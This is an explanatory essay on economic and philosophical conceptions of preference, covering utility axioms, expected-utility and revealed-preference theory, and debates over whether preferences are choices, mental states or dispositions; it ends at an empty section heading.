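# Economic and broader psychological conceptions of preference

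## What does an economist mean by a preference?

A preference is a comparison between options from an agent's point of view, as when she prefers tea to coffee, or a quiet job to a well-paid one. The notion is central to economics, decision theory and much of moral philosophy, and economists have given it its most exact form. In their usage, an agent has a consistent ranking of every option she might face, and she chooses the highest-ranked option available. When the results of a choice are uncertain, she chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible results are, weighted by how likely each one is. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have also used the word for minds that fit this account poorly, such as people who cannot say which of two careers they prefer, animals, and computer programs. They have even applied it to believing,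 inferring and wanting, which don't involve choosing from a set of options. To judge what the notion loses in these broader uses, we need to know what the economic version provides.

### Ranking the options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because preferring something involves weighing it against something else, whereas calling it good evaluates it alone. A preference is also subjective in that it belongs to someone, which makes it different from an impersonal claim that x is better than y.

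The textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) introduces the formal version with an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent ticks one of three answers: she prefers x to y, she prefers y to x, or she regards them as equally desirable. Her preferences are the answers she would give, even if she has never seen such a questionnaire. They may concern things she will never choose between, such as tomorrow's weather or how she would have lived 3,000 years ago. She cannot answer "I like x much better than y", so the questionnaire doesn't record the intensity of her preferences. She also cannot answer "I cannot compare them".

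Economists encode the answers in a single relation, weak preference. The expression x ≽ y means that the agent finds x at least as good as y. Two further relations follow from it:

- Strict preference: x ≻ y if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x.
- Indifference: x ∼ y if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

The relation must then satisfy two axioms:

- Completeness: for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).
- Transitivity: for any options x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

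Completeness rules out unranked pairs but allows indifference, since an indifferent agent has compared the two options and found them equally good. Transitivity is more demanding than it looks, because it also applies to indifference. If x ∼ y and y ∼ z, then weak preference holds in both directions between each pair, so by transitivity x ∼ z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, starting with black coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. An agent who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may well be indifferent between any two neighbours. Transitivity then requires her to be indifferent between black coffee and coffee with 999 grains of sugar, which she plainly need not be.

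Given the two axioms, we can number any finite set of options to match the agent's ranking. Such a set always has a worst option. If we start at any option and keep moving to a strictly worse one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so we must eventually run out of moves. By completeness, every other option is at least as good as the one where we stop. Osborne and Rubinstein use this fact to assign the numbers. They give 1 to the worst option, or to all the worst options if several tie, and remove what they have numbered. They then give 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until nothing is left. If the agent's ranking is a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, then d gets 1, b and c get 2, and a gets 3. The result is a utility function u, for which u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

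These numbers show only the order of the options. Osborne and Rubinstein give 5, −1, −1 and −17 as utilities for the same four-option ranking, and these work equally well, as does any other assignment that keeps the order. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. Jon Doyle's survey of economic rationality for artificial intelligence researchers, *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), compares it to lining people up by height, where the tenth smallest person in a room is not necessarily twice as tall as the fifth smallest.

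A utility function cannot always represent complete and transitive preferences over an infinite set. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema-goer who wants above all to sit far back and, between seats equally far back, prefers the one closer to the left-hand exit. If the cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, we can represent her ranking by giving the seats utilities from 1 to 2,000. If she could sit at any point on a continuous floor, her ranking would still be complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers could represent it. Economists usually add a continuity condition to exclude such cases.

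### Adding uncertainty

Most choices have uncertain results, so in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern let the agent rank lotteries. A lottery p gives each outcome x with probability p(x), and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives one result with probability 1. Lotteries can be prizes in other lotteries. The lottery αp + (1 − α)r gives a chance α of playing p and a chance 1 − α of playing r. Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries, and the theory adds two more axioms.

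- Independence: for any lotteries p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, there is some probability α for which αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q.

Suppose a coin toss decides the agent's holiday, and tails means staying at home whatever she does. Independence requires her to choose between two holidays for heads just as she would if there were no coin, since the result of tails is the same either way. Abram Demski, in a short guide to the theorem, explains continuity as the claim that mixing two gambles with the right probability can reach any point between them in the agent's ranking. The axiom excludes any outcome so good or so terrible that even the smallest chance of it would outweigh everything else.

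Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility. There is a function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q), where

EU(p) = Σ p(x)u(x),

the sum running over all possible outcomes x. A result of this kind is a representation theorem: it starts from axioms about preferences and ends with a numerical function that describes them, together with a statement of how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

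To see how the theorem works, suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she is indifferent between B and the lottery, u(B) is also 0.7.

From that one observation, we can work out choices nobody has yet seen her make. Suppose she can have either an even chance of B or C, or a lottery with a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C. The first has expected utility 0.35 and the second 0.4, so she should take the second. The axioms give the same answer without utilities. By independence, we can replace B in the first lottery with the gamble she considers equal to it, which gives a 0.35 chance of A and a 0.65 chance of C. Both lotteries now have the same two prizes, and the second offers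 a better chance of A, which she prefers. The general proof uses the same substitution. By continuity, each outcome is equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so by independence every lottery is equivalent to one that gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst.

The choice of 1 and 0 as the utilities of A and C was arbitrary. If we set u(A) = 120 and u(C) = 20 instead, u(B) must be 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. The even chance of B or C now has expected utility 55 and the other lottery 60, so the second still ranks higher. Every new number is 100 times the old one plus 20. In general, once we pick values for A and C, with A's the higher, the agent's indifferences fix all the rest. So if U represents her preferences, the other functions that do so through expected utility are exactly those of the form aU + b, with a positive. Adding b changes every lottery's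 expected utility by the same amount, because probabilities sum to 1, and multiplying by a positive a scales all the differences equally. A negative a would reverse the ranking. Squaring the original numbers would keep A above B above C, but it would give B the value 0.49, which contradicts the observed indifference.

Utility of this sort is cardinal, like temperature in degrees Celsius. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so ratios of utilities are meaningless (B has 70% of A's utility on one scale and 75% on the other). Differences in utility can still be compared, because the step from C to B is seven-thirds of the step from B to A on both scales.

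Utility isn't proportional to money either. If A is $100, B is $50 and C is nothing, the lottery pays $70 on average. The agent values it no more than a sure $50, so she is willing to give up $20 on average to avoid the risk. Her utilities already reflect this risk aversion. Doyle similarly notes that a bicycle designed to fit the average-size rider perfectly would be a poor fit for a population of tall adults and short children.

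### Where the probabilities come from

In a lottery the probabilities come with the option, as they do at a roulette table. A horse race has no official odds of that sort. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, use this contrast to introduce the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's agent ranks acts, where an act f assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s that the world might be in: this horse wins, or that one does. If her ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there is a utility function u and also a probability p, which one reads as her own degree of belief, such that she weakly prefers f to g exactly when

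Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)).

An agent's preference ranking can reveal her beliefs as well as her desires. Doyle sketches a method for inferring them that the philosopher Frank Ramsey found in the 1920s. The agent compares two bets on a proposition whose truth does not matter to her in itself. One bet gives her A if the proposition is true and C if it is false, and the other gives her C if it is true and A if it is false. If she prefers A to C but is indifferent between the bets, she must think the proposition is as likely to be true as false. More elaborate bets then measure her other beliefs. It is essential that she not care about the proposition itself, since a fan's bets on her own team mix what she expects with what she hopes for. In Savage's theory, the probability is unique, and the utility is again unique up to aU + b.

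### What the axioms buy

An economist who accepts the axioms gets four things in return.

1. Every option has a number, so that arithmetic can replace a long list of pairwise comparisons.
2. The numbers are nearly unique. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, two observers of the same agent must arrive at the same utilities.
3. Any finite menu has a definite set of best choices. It is never empty, and if it contains several options the agent is indifferent among them.
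4. Some patterns of behaviour would refute the theory.

For a finite set, the axioms of completeness and transitivity are enough to rank the options by number and guarantee a set of best choices. Making the numbers nearly unique also requires independence and continuity, which rule out much more behaviour.

None of this requires the agent to calculate. Doyle distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by comparing alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which simply turn out to be best. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose well without much thought. Because the theory does not depend on how an agent chooses, it is tempting to apply it to animals and machines.

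According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, an agent's choices from finite menus fit some complete and transitive ranking if and only if they obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if she picks x when y is available, she may not elsewhere pick y and reject x. Someone who picks fish from a menu of fish and beef, but picks beef and rejects fish once the waiter adds chicken, violates the axiom, so no such ranking fits their choices. The agent in the worked example would refute expected utility by taking the even chance of B or C.

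Such violations are easy to find. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire that asked people to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time. Of about 1,300 sets of answers collected by April 2018, only 15% contained no intransitivity, and the median respondent violated transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible triples. One triple included the same Paris weekend twice, with its features listed in a different order. Nearly all respondents were indifferent between the two descriptions, but a quarter were intransitive on this triple because they compared the third package differently with each description. The questionnaire was long and tiring, and respondents had nothing at stake. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who learn of their intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and revise their answers.

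Choices that seem to violate the axioms of preference may not refute them, for two reasons. First, Doyle's preferences are instantaneous, so an apparent reversal may only mean that the agent changed her mind between choices. Second, the axioms can be treated as advice, and people's failure to follow advice does not refute it. Blume and Easley quote the economist Jacob Marschak, who in 1950 allowed the axioms to be read both as an idealised approximation to what people do and as recommendations to them. Blume and Easley complain that economists switch between these readings, defending transitivity as good advice and then using it as a statement of fact.

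### From pleasure to bare ranking

Earlier thinkers used utility to explain preferences, not just to represent them. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham treated utility as the pleasure an action produced minus the pain, and held that people preferred what gave them more of it. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras put the maximisation of utility at the centre of economic analysis. According to Doyle, economists who wanted to explain everyday actions in terms of pleasure and pain had to postulate some rather exotic pleasures and pains. Nobody could measure these, either. At the turn of the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that, without an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things.

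This reversed the explanation of preference. Bentham's agent prefers x because x has more utility, whereas for Pareto's successors x has a higher utility number because the agent prefers it. Economists lost little of practical value in the change. Blume and Easley recount that by the 1930s economists generally recognised that a consumer's demand depends only on the shape of her indifference curves, which join bundles of goods she ranks as equal, and that any ordinal utility function that represents her preferences yields the same curves. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen proposed dropping cardinal utility altogether, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tried to define preference by choice alone.

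So economists deliberately removed the psychology of pleasure and regarded this as progress. Hicks and Allen, however, still took preferences to be real mental evaluations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later reintroduced cardinal utilities, but unlike Bentham's, theirs did not measure pleasure. A utility of 0.7 for B indicates which gamble the agent ranks equal to B, not that B would give her seven-tenths as much pleasure as A.

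### Two directions of broadening

Economists simplified the concept of preference so much that others could try to apply it to new subjects. Doyle has worked on doing this for decades, and his paper *Prospects for Preferences* (2004) is one source of the question of how far the economic conception can be extended. His 1992 survey already contains the reasons for extending it in two directions.

Some minds do not satisfy the axioms. The theory assumes that an agent has preferences among all possibilities and probabilities for all contingencies, but Doyle observes that for many realistic problems an agent has neither, or has preferences that conflict. People who meet a situation they have never considered try to decide what to prefer rather than conclude that they are irrational. Psychologists have recently made the same complaint. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025)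 rejects completeness both as a norm and as a description of human psychology, and offers a rational analysis of choice without it. The difficulty is greater for an artificial agent, whose preferences may come from a designer and may differ from the designer's own, by mistake or by intent.

Preferences can also apply to mental processes other than choosing what to do. Logic determines which inferences are sound, but a reasoner who drew every sound inference would spend most of her time on worthless ones, so she needs some way to rank them. On Doyle's account, the worth of a conclusion depends on what the question was, how reliable the answer is, and whether it arrives in time to be useful, and these are matters of utility. An agent may therefore prefer one line of inquiry to another. If one reads a default rule (a rule that allows a conclusion unless something known defeats it) as a preference,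 she may also prefer one set of beliefs to another.

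## Is an economic preference a pattern of choice or a state of mind?

The axioms of completeness and transitivity describe a relation between options but don't specify what that relation is. If a shopper buys consistently, her purchases satisfy the axioms. Her opinions about what is worth having may satisfy them too, including opinions she never acts on. Some economists and philosophers identify her preferences with the pattern in her purchases, and others with her opinions. The disagreement affects which minds can have preferences. A pigeon makes choices but may have no opinions, so it might have preferences only on the first view. On the second view, a bedridden person may have many preferences about things she has no chance to choose.

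### The consistent shopper

The first tradition began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to define preference by choice alone. He started from what a consumer buys and imposed a single restriction, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses one bundle of goods over another, she must not choose the second over the first elsewhere. Historians disagree about how much psychology he wanted to remove. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), the philosopher Francesco Guala notes that Samuelson introduced the term "revealed preference" only in 1948, and that the word "revealed" suggests there is something behind the choices.

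Suppose a shopper has $10 a week to spend on apples and loaves of bread. In week 1, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In week 2, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 loaves (her purchase in week 1) | $10 | $8 |
| 4 apples, 2 loaves (her purchase in week 2) | $8 | $10 |

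In week 1 she could have had the second basket for $8 and spent the change on two more apples. If she would rather have more food than less, she must prefer the basket she bought. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 shows that she prefers the second basket, and no ranking can contain both preferences.

Over many weeks the contradictions can be less direct. She might buy A when she could afford B, buy B when she could afford C, and then buy C when A was cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference excludes both direct and indirect contradictions. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If she buys x at prices p, her purchase directly reveals that x is at least as good as any basket y for which p·x ≥ p·y, since she could have afforded y. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, and she bought y at prices q, the axiom requires that q·y ≤ q·x, meaning that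 x was not cheaper than y when she bought y. The two may have cost the same, since she may be indifferent between them. In the earlier two-basket example, the chain has one link, and the axiom fails because the first basket cost $8 when she bought the second for $10.

Samuelson's restriction did not imply everything that the existing theory of demand did. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger condition that did, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). In its modern form, Afriat's theorem is that such a list satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in the amounts of the goods, for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

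To see what the theorem provides, suppose she had instead bought 6 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, and 2 apples and 6 loaves in week 2. Each basket cost $10 in the week she bought it and would have cost $14 in the other, so the purchases do not contradict each other. One utility function that fits them is

u(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b,

where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves. The two expressions are simply the costs of the basket in week 1 and week 2. Both of her baskets have a utility of 10. In week 1 she could not afford any basket for which a + 2b was more than 10, so nothing within her means had a higher utility than what she bought. The same holds for 2a + b in week 2.

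If we change the first expression to a + 2b + 1, the function still fits both purchases, but the first basket now has a utility of 11 and the second a utility of 10. According to the original function, she is indifferent between the baskets. According to the new one, she prefers the first, and we cannot tell from her purchases which function is right. Someone who thinks of preferences as mental will say that she has an attitude to these baskets that her purchases have not yet revealed. Someone who thinks of preferences as patterns of choice must either wait for more purchases or conclude that there is no further fact about her preference between the two baskets.

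Satisfying the generalized axiom may also be too easy to mean much. If prices stay the same but the shopper's budget rises to $20 in week 2, and she spends it all, she could not have afforded her second basket in week 1, so her purchases cannot contradict each other, whatever she buys. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, therefore use a measure of success that accounts for how demanding the test was. After applying it to panel data, they concluded that it could radically change assessments of how well economic theory performs.

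### Economics without psychology

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a particularly radical modern defence of the behavioural reading in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Two of their critics, Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them:

- Only people's choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
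- Two theories that imply the same choices have the same content.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

If an economic preference is only a pattern of choice, an interview or a brain scan can't show that an economist's theory of someone's preferences is wrong, as long as the theory gets that person's choices right.

Dietrich and List reject all three claims, but they point out that one could accept the first without the others. An archaeologist uses evidence such as broken pots to develop theories about how people lived, and an economist could likewise use only data on choices to try to discover what people want. They also doubt that the range of evidence should stay fixed, since physicists have repeatedly found ways to detect things that earlier generations could only postulate. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question,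 so Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, on which people settle for an option that is good enough, should not be ruled out in advance, even though it may be false.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a more moderate defence of the behavioural reading, without denying that mental states exist or that scientists can study them. She argues that people choose in many ways, from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and that economists gain by putting all of this in a black box. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds that decision theory can then apply to every consistent chooser, including rats and pigeons, whatever its psychology. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, similarly argues that one can treat statements about preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the rest of the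 positivist philosophy once associated with this view.

Thoma also argues against the mental reading. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No single ranking of coffee and tea fits both choices. To make her consistent, we must describe the options in more detail, as coffee on a morning without a meeting, tea on a morning with one, and so on for anything else that could affect her choice. But on Monday she need not have thought about meetings. We would ordinarily explain her behaviour only by her liking for coffee and, on Tuesday, her wish to stay calm. Thoma concludes that it is implausible to attribute to her a mental ranking of the detailed options, and that this ranking would not explain her choice anyway. It is better to treat the ranking as a description of her choices and use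 it to work out her simpler desires.

### The wrong box

The main objection to the behavioural reading is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A host offers Nora a choice of two closed boxes, one containing chocolates and the other raisins. She would much rather have the chocolates, but she wrongly believes they are in the left-hand box, so she takes it and gets the raisins. Ben loves raisins and knows where they are, so when offered the same choice, he also takes the left-hand box. Someone who saw only what they took and what they got would conclude that both prefer raisins.

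We can't infer what Nora wants or where she thinks the chocolates are from her choice alone, but if we know one, we can infer the other. Guala makes the same point with two friends who go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he thinks his favourite is closed.

We can learn more from further choices. Suppose the host offers $10 to anyone who points to the box with the chocolates. If both guests want the money, Nora will point to the left and Ben to the right, which shows that their beliefs differ. Ramsey's bets and Savage's theorem rely on the same idea. But we still have to assume that Nora understands the host's offer as we do. If she thinks he is asking about the raisins, her answer will mislead us about her beliefs, just as her choice of box misled us about her preferences. Each new choice rules out some explanations but requires a new assumption about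 what she thinks she is choosing.

Guala thinks this defeats any attempt to rid economics of mental states, since we can infer preferences from choices only if we take beliefs into account. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, agrees that we must consider beliefs but thinks we can do so in a limited way. On this view, an economist should describe the options as the agent sees them. Nora then chose what she thought were chocolates over what she thought were raisins, and we can still identify her preference with that choice. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and holds that it leaves the reasons for revealed preference theory intact.

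Beck doubts that the mentalism can remain so limited. Thoma requires the description of an option to agree with what the agent believes about it and to include any feature whose apparent presence or absence would change her choice. The colour of the box may not matter to Nora, but what she thinks is inside it does. Beck says a feature like this makes a difference because her preferences respond to it. If so, Thoma's rule picks out the same features as a rule that appeals openly to preferences. Thoma could reply that economists can find out which features make a difference by varying them, without a theory of why they do. That would still treat the mind as a black box, but economists would need the same information as their opponents, which was Beck's complaint.

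### Preference as evaluation

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the best-known account of economic preferences as mental states. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2011), he argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, and he rejects definitions in terms of choice or self-interest. "Total" is the unusual part of this definition. In everyday speech, someone may go to a dull family dinner out of duty although she would prefer to stay at home. On Hausman's account, her sense of duty counts towards her preference, so if she goes willingly, she prefers to go. Her ranking of the two evenings by how much she would enjoy them is only a partial evaluation.

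Hausman infers from the way economists use preferences that a preference takes into account everything that affects a person's choice, including duty. Besides assuming that preferences are complete and transitive, economists tacitly assume that people choose what they most prefer from the options they know they have. If preferences left out duty, and duty sometimes affected what people did, then preferences and beliefs would not be enough to predict their choices.

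The mental reading also allows a person to have preferences about outcomes she does not choose between. A voter chooses only how to vote, but her preference for one candidate to win helps explain her vote. In a game where Ann moves first and Bob then picks from the outcomes she has left open, Ann has to consider how good each of those outcomes would be for her. She must also consider what Bob would have done after moves that she decides not to make. Hausman argues that if preferences covered only an agent's actual options, game theory would be impossible and explanations of choice would be trivial, since we could say only that the agent chose x because she preferred it to the alternatives.

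Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) considers two objections to revealed preference: that a choice can't explain itself, and that a good theory should give the causes of what it explains. She argues that both depend on a particular view of explanation, and defends revealed preference with a different one, on which we explain things by unifying them. On that view, a ranking that brings hundreds of purchases under one description would explain something about them even if it caused none of them.

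Beck thinks economists can have more than this. Suppose we have watched Thoma's coffee drinker only on mornings without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea correctly summarises her choices so far, but it is already wrong as a description of whatever produces them, because a meeting would make her switch to tea. When we attribute a utility function to someone, we rule out some of the ways in which her choices might have come about, even if we leave the details open.

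Dietrich and List have a more general argument that preferences are mental states. Nearly every theory of economic decisions contains something that plays the role of preference and something that plays the role of belief. In other sciences, when our best theories require quarks or electromagnetic fields, we provisionally accept that these exist, unless we have separate reasons to doubt the theories. If economics is a normal science, we should treat preferences and beliefs the same way. Psychologically richer theories of choice also attribute preferences and beliefs to people, so people's frequent violations of the economic axioms give little reason to doubt that these states exist. Dietrich and List accept that economic models idealise the states, as a physicist's model of a volcano simplifies the volcano.

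An example from the economist Amartya Sen illustrates what the behavioural reading leaves out. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. If the host has already removed the large apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness or trying to win his host's approval, and these explanations can predict the same choices at dinner. On the mental reading, there is still a fact about which explanation is correct, and we could look for it by asking him or watching what he does when he eats alone.

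The mental states that Dietrich and List have in mind need not be conscious thoughts. Dietrich and List draw on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a preference because of the role it plays. Roughly, beliefs represent the world and preferences motivate action. Beck uses functionalism to answer Thoma. A functionalist can also leave the details of the mechanism in a black box, and can take the role of preference from economic theory instead of everyday talk about desires. The coffee drinker's preference might then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings. Much of it could be unconscious, and the part that responds to meetings need not be active on a quiet Monday.

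### One disposition, many mechanisms

Guala rejects both readings. He takes preferences to be dispositions, like the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble because it dissolves if you put it in water, and we can know this without any chemistry. A preference is likewise a disposition to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, and those circumstances include the agent's beliefs. Guala represents the idea as

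C [+ causal basis] → B,

where C is the circumstances, B is the behaviour, and the brackets contain whatever mechanism connects them. An economist can leave the contents of the brackets unspecified.

The mechanism behind a preference can vary even within one person. Guala imagines a man who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. He refuses it the next time because the thought of it makes him feel sick, the time after that because he remembers the illness and decides against it, and later out of habit. He has a preference against pepperoni pizza on all three occasions.

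The variation is greater between different kinds of agent. Suppose a car buyer ranks three cars as follows:

- Comfort: X, then Y, then Z.
- Speed: Z, then X, then Y.
- Price: Y, then Z, then X.

A car buyer saves effort by comparing two cars at a time and choosing the one that wins on more criteria. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and the explanation for this cycle is psychological. Now suppose that X, Y and Z are candidates for a university post, and that a hiring committee of three votes on two candidates at a time. Each member ranks the candidates in the order that one of the three criteria ranked the cars. The committee's preferences form the same cycle, although each member's ranking is transitive. We might help the car buyer by encouraging her to weigh the criteria against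 each other, but to help the committee we would have to change its voting rules.

Guala argues from examples like the committee that preferences are not always mental states in any sense that interests psychologists. Dietrich and List could say that the committee has mental states too, since something in it plays the right role. Guala replies that this would be useful only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, which he thinks unlikely. He compares preference to force in physics, an abstract notion that different theories have to fill in for different cases. But he does not apply the notion to everything that behaves regularly. If an addict took the same amount of a drug whatever it cost, the theory of choice would not explain his habit, though Guala adds that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive to cost.

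In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner (2018) argues that Hausman is wrong about what preferences are in economics and was mistaken to look for an explicit definition, because economists don't need one. He thinks the axioms, together with the way economists use them to explain and predict behaviour, can give the term enough meaning. Angner grants that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory. If Angner is right, we can ask how well the theory works for a new kind of agent without first settling what a preference is.

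### Hausman's replies

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, answers all three critics. Angner had objected that Hausman's account commits economists to an implausible theory of how people form preferences, in which they weigh every relevant consideration before ranking their options. Hausman says he never meant this, though he concedes that some of his wording suggested it. A total evaluation includes everything that influences the agent's choice apart from her beliefs and constraints, but it may rest on a whim or on ignorance. Nobody could produce a complete and transitive ranking of everything, so the axioms are an idealisation, which works reasonably well for a choice between a few cars. Angner is right that important post-war economists refused to say anything about the mind, but Hausman thinks they misdescribed their own practice.

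He makes a similar point against Thoma's argument about coffee and tea. Ordinary choices, like ordinary desires, are too coarse to stay the same in every context. Even if we have recorded many of someone's drinks, she may surprise us by having tea on a quiet day because her throat is sore. We have to refine the options on either reading, and we can stop when the remaining differences don't matter for the case at hand.

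Hausman also finds Thoma's limited mentalism awkward. If we describe options as the agent sees them, Nora and Ben made different choices, since she chose what she took to be chocolates and he chose raisins. Yet anyone watching would have seen both take the left-hand box. We can therefore no longer simply observe the choices in Thoma's theory.

Hausman's main argument concerns people who have never faced a given choice. Most of us have never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but may well prefer one of them. If preferences are actual choices, either we have no such preference, or we count as preferring the toast merely because we have never chosen the bran flakes when toast was available. Thoma can appeal instead to what we would choose. But saying that someone would choose the toast attributes to her a current disposition to choose it if she believed she had the choice,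 and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference.

Hausman concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, and that these preferences have a different causal basis from human ones. His own account therefore covers only human preferences and is less general than one that identifies preferences with choices. The concession also limits his argument against Thoma. Guala thinks that a committee's beliefs may consist in what is in its files and what its rules allow it to consider. If so, its dispositions can depend on its beliefs without being mental.

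### Choosing without judging, judging without choosing

A robot might drive to the nearest charging point, but go further if the nearest one is slow enough. It would trade distance against speed consistently without ever judging one thing better than another. On Thoma's reading, the robot has preferences because it responds consistently to what it registers about its options. Guala would agree, and would look to engineering to explain them. For Dietrich and List, whether it has preferences depends on whether something inside it plays the motivating role. If something does, the robot has a mental state in the functionalist's undemanding sense. Hausman's original definition excludes the robot, but since his concession to Guala he can allow it preferences of a different kind from ours. None of these authors requires the robot to enjoy a fast charge or to think that it ought to have one.

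An agent who can judge but not act is harder to classify. Someone who is completely paralysed may still have firm views about which of two visitors she would like to see. She has no preference between them if preferences are actual choices, but she may have one if preferences are dispositions to choose, just as salt in a dry jar is still soluble. She would ask for the visitor she now favours if she could move or speak again. Hausman's account gives the same result, because she has evaluated the two visits even though she cannot act on her evaluation.

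Imagine a mind that can judge some states of the world better than others, but has never been able to choose and has no mechanism for choosing. We cannot say that it would choose what it judges best if we gave it the ability to act, because that would depend on how we connected its judgements to its actions. Hausman's account doesn't clearly include this mind either, because in his reply to Angner he explains evaluations as rankings that influence choices, and this mind makes none. It might rank the same states separately by how pleasant they are, how fair they are, and how interesting they would be to watch, and each ranking could be complete and transitive. A person's total ranking is the one that determines what she does, but none of these three rankings determines any action, so none could count as the mind's preference on that basis.

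## Can a mind have preferences without ranking everything?

Hausman concedes that nobody could rank everything and treats completeness as an idealisation. Another response is to drop the axiom and see how much of the theory remains. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought this might be more realistic. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) quotes a passage in which they allow for someone who can neither say which of two alternatives she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. An agent might be in this position because she judges options by several standards that sometimes conflict, or because she has only a list of goals to go on, such as living near work and living somewhere quiet.

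### Gaps and ties

Suppose Ruth has two job offers, one teaching at a school and one playing in an orchestra, and prefers neither to the other. She may think they are equally good, or she may not have ranked them. The small-improvement test distinguishes these cases. Suppose the school offers another $500 a year, and she prefers the better-paid school job to the original one. If she thought the two original jobs were equally good, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid school job to the orchestra job too. If she still has no preference between those two, she had not ranked the original jobs.

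The test can reveal a gap but cannot rule one out. If the school had offered another $50,000, Ruth might have preferred it even though she had never ranked the original jobs. The test also relies on transitivity. A defender of completeness could say that Ruth is indifferent between the orchestra and both versions of the school job, and that indifference is not transitive, as with the cups of coffee. But the coffee drinker cannot taste a single grain of sugar, whereas Ruth notices the $500 and wants it, so a gap is the more natural explanation.

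Karni and Vierø build the same idea into their definitions, which start from strict preference alone. An agent is indifferent between two options if everything she strictly prefers to either one she also strictly prefers to the other. If she strictly prefers neither option and is not indifferent between them, they are noncomparable. Ruth prefers the better-paid school job to the original one but not to the orchestra, so the original school job and the orchestra are noncomparable.

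The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that an agent could resolve in only one way, in several ways, or not at all. Ruth may discover on reflection that she has preferred the orchestra all along, or reflection might lead her to either job, depending on what she happens to think about. One of the encyclopedia's examples of a gap that may be impossible to resolve is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. An economist can treat only the first kind of gap as ignorance about a complete ranking that already exists.

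### Several utility functions at once

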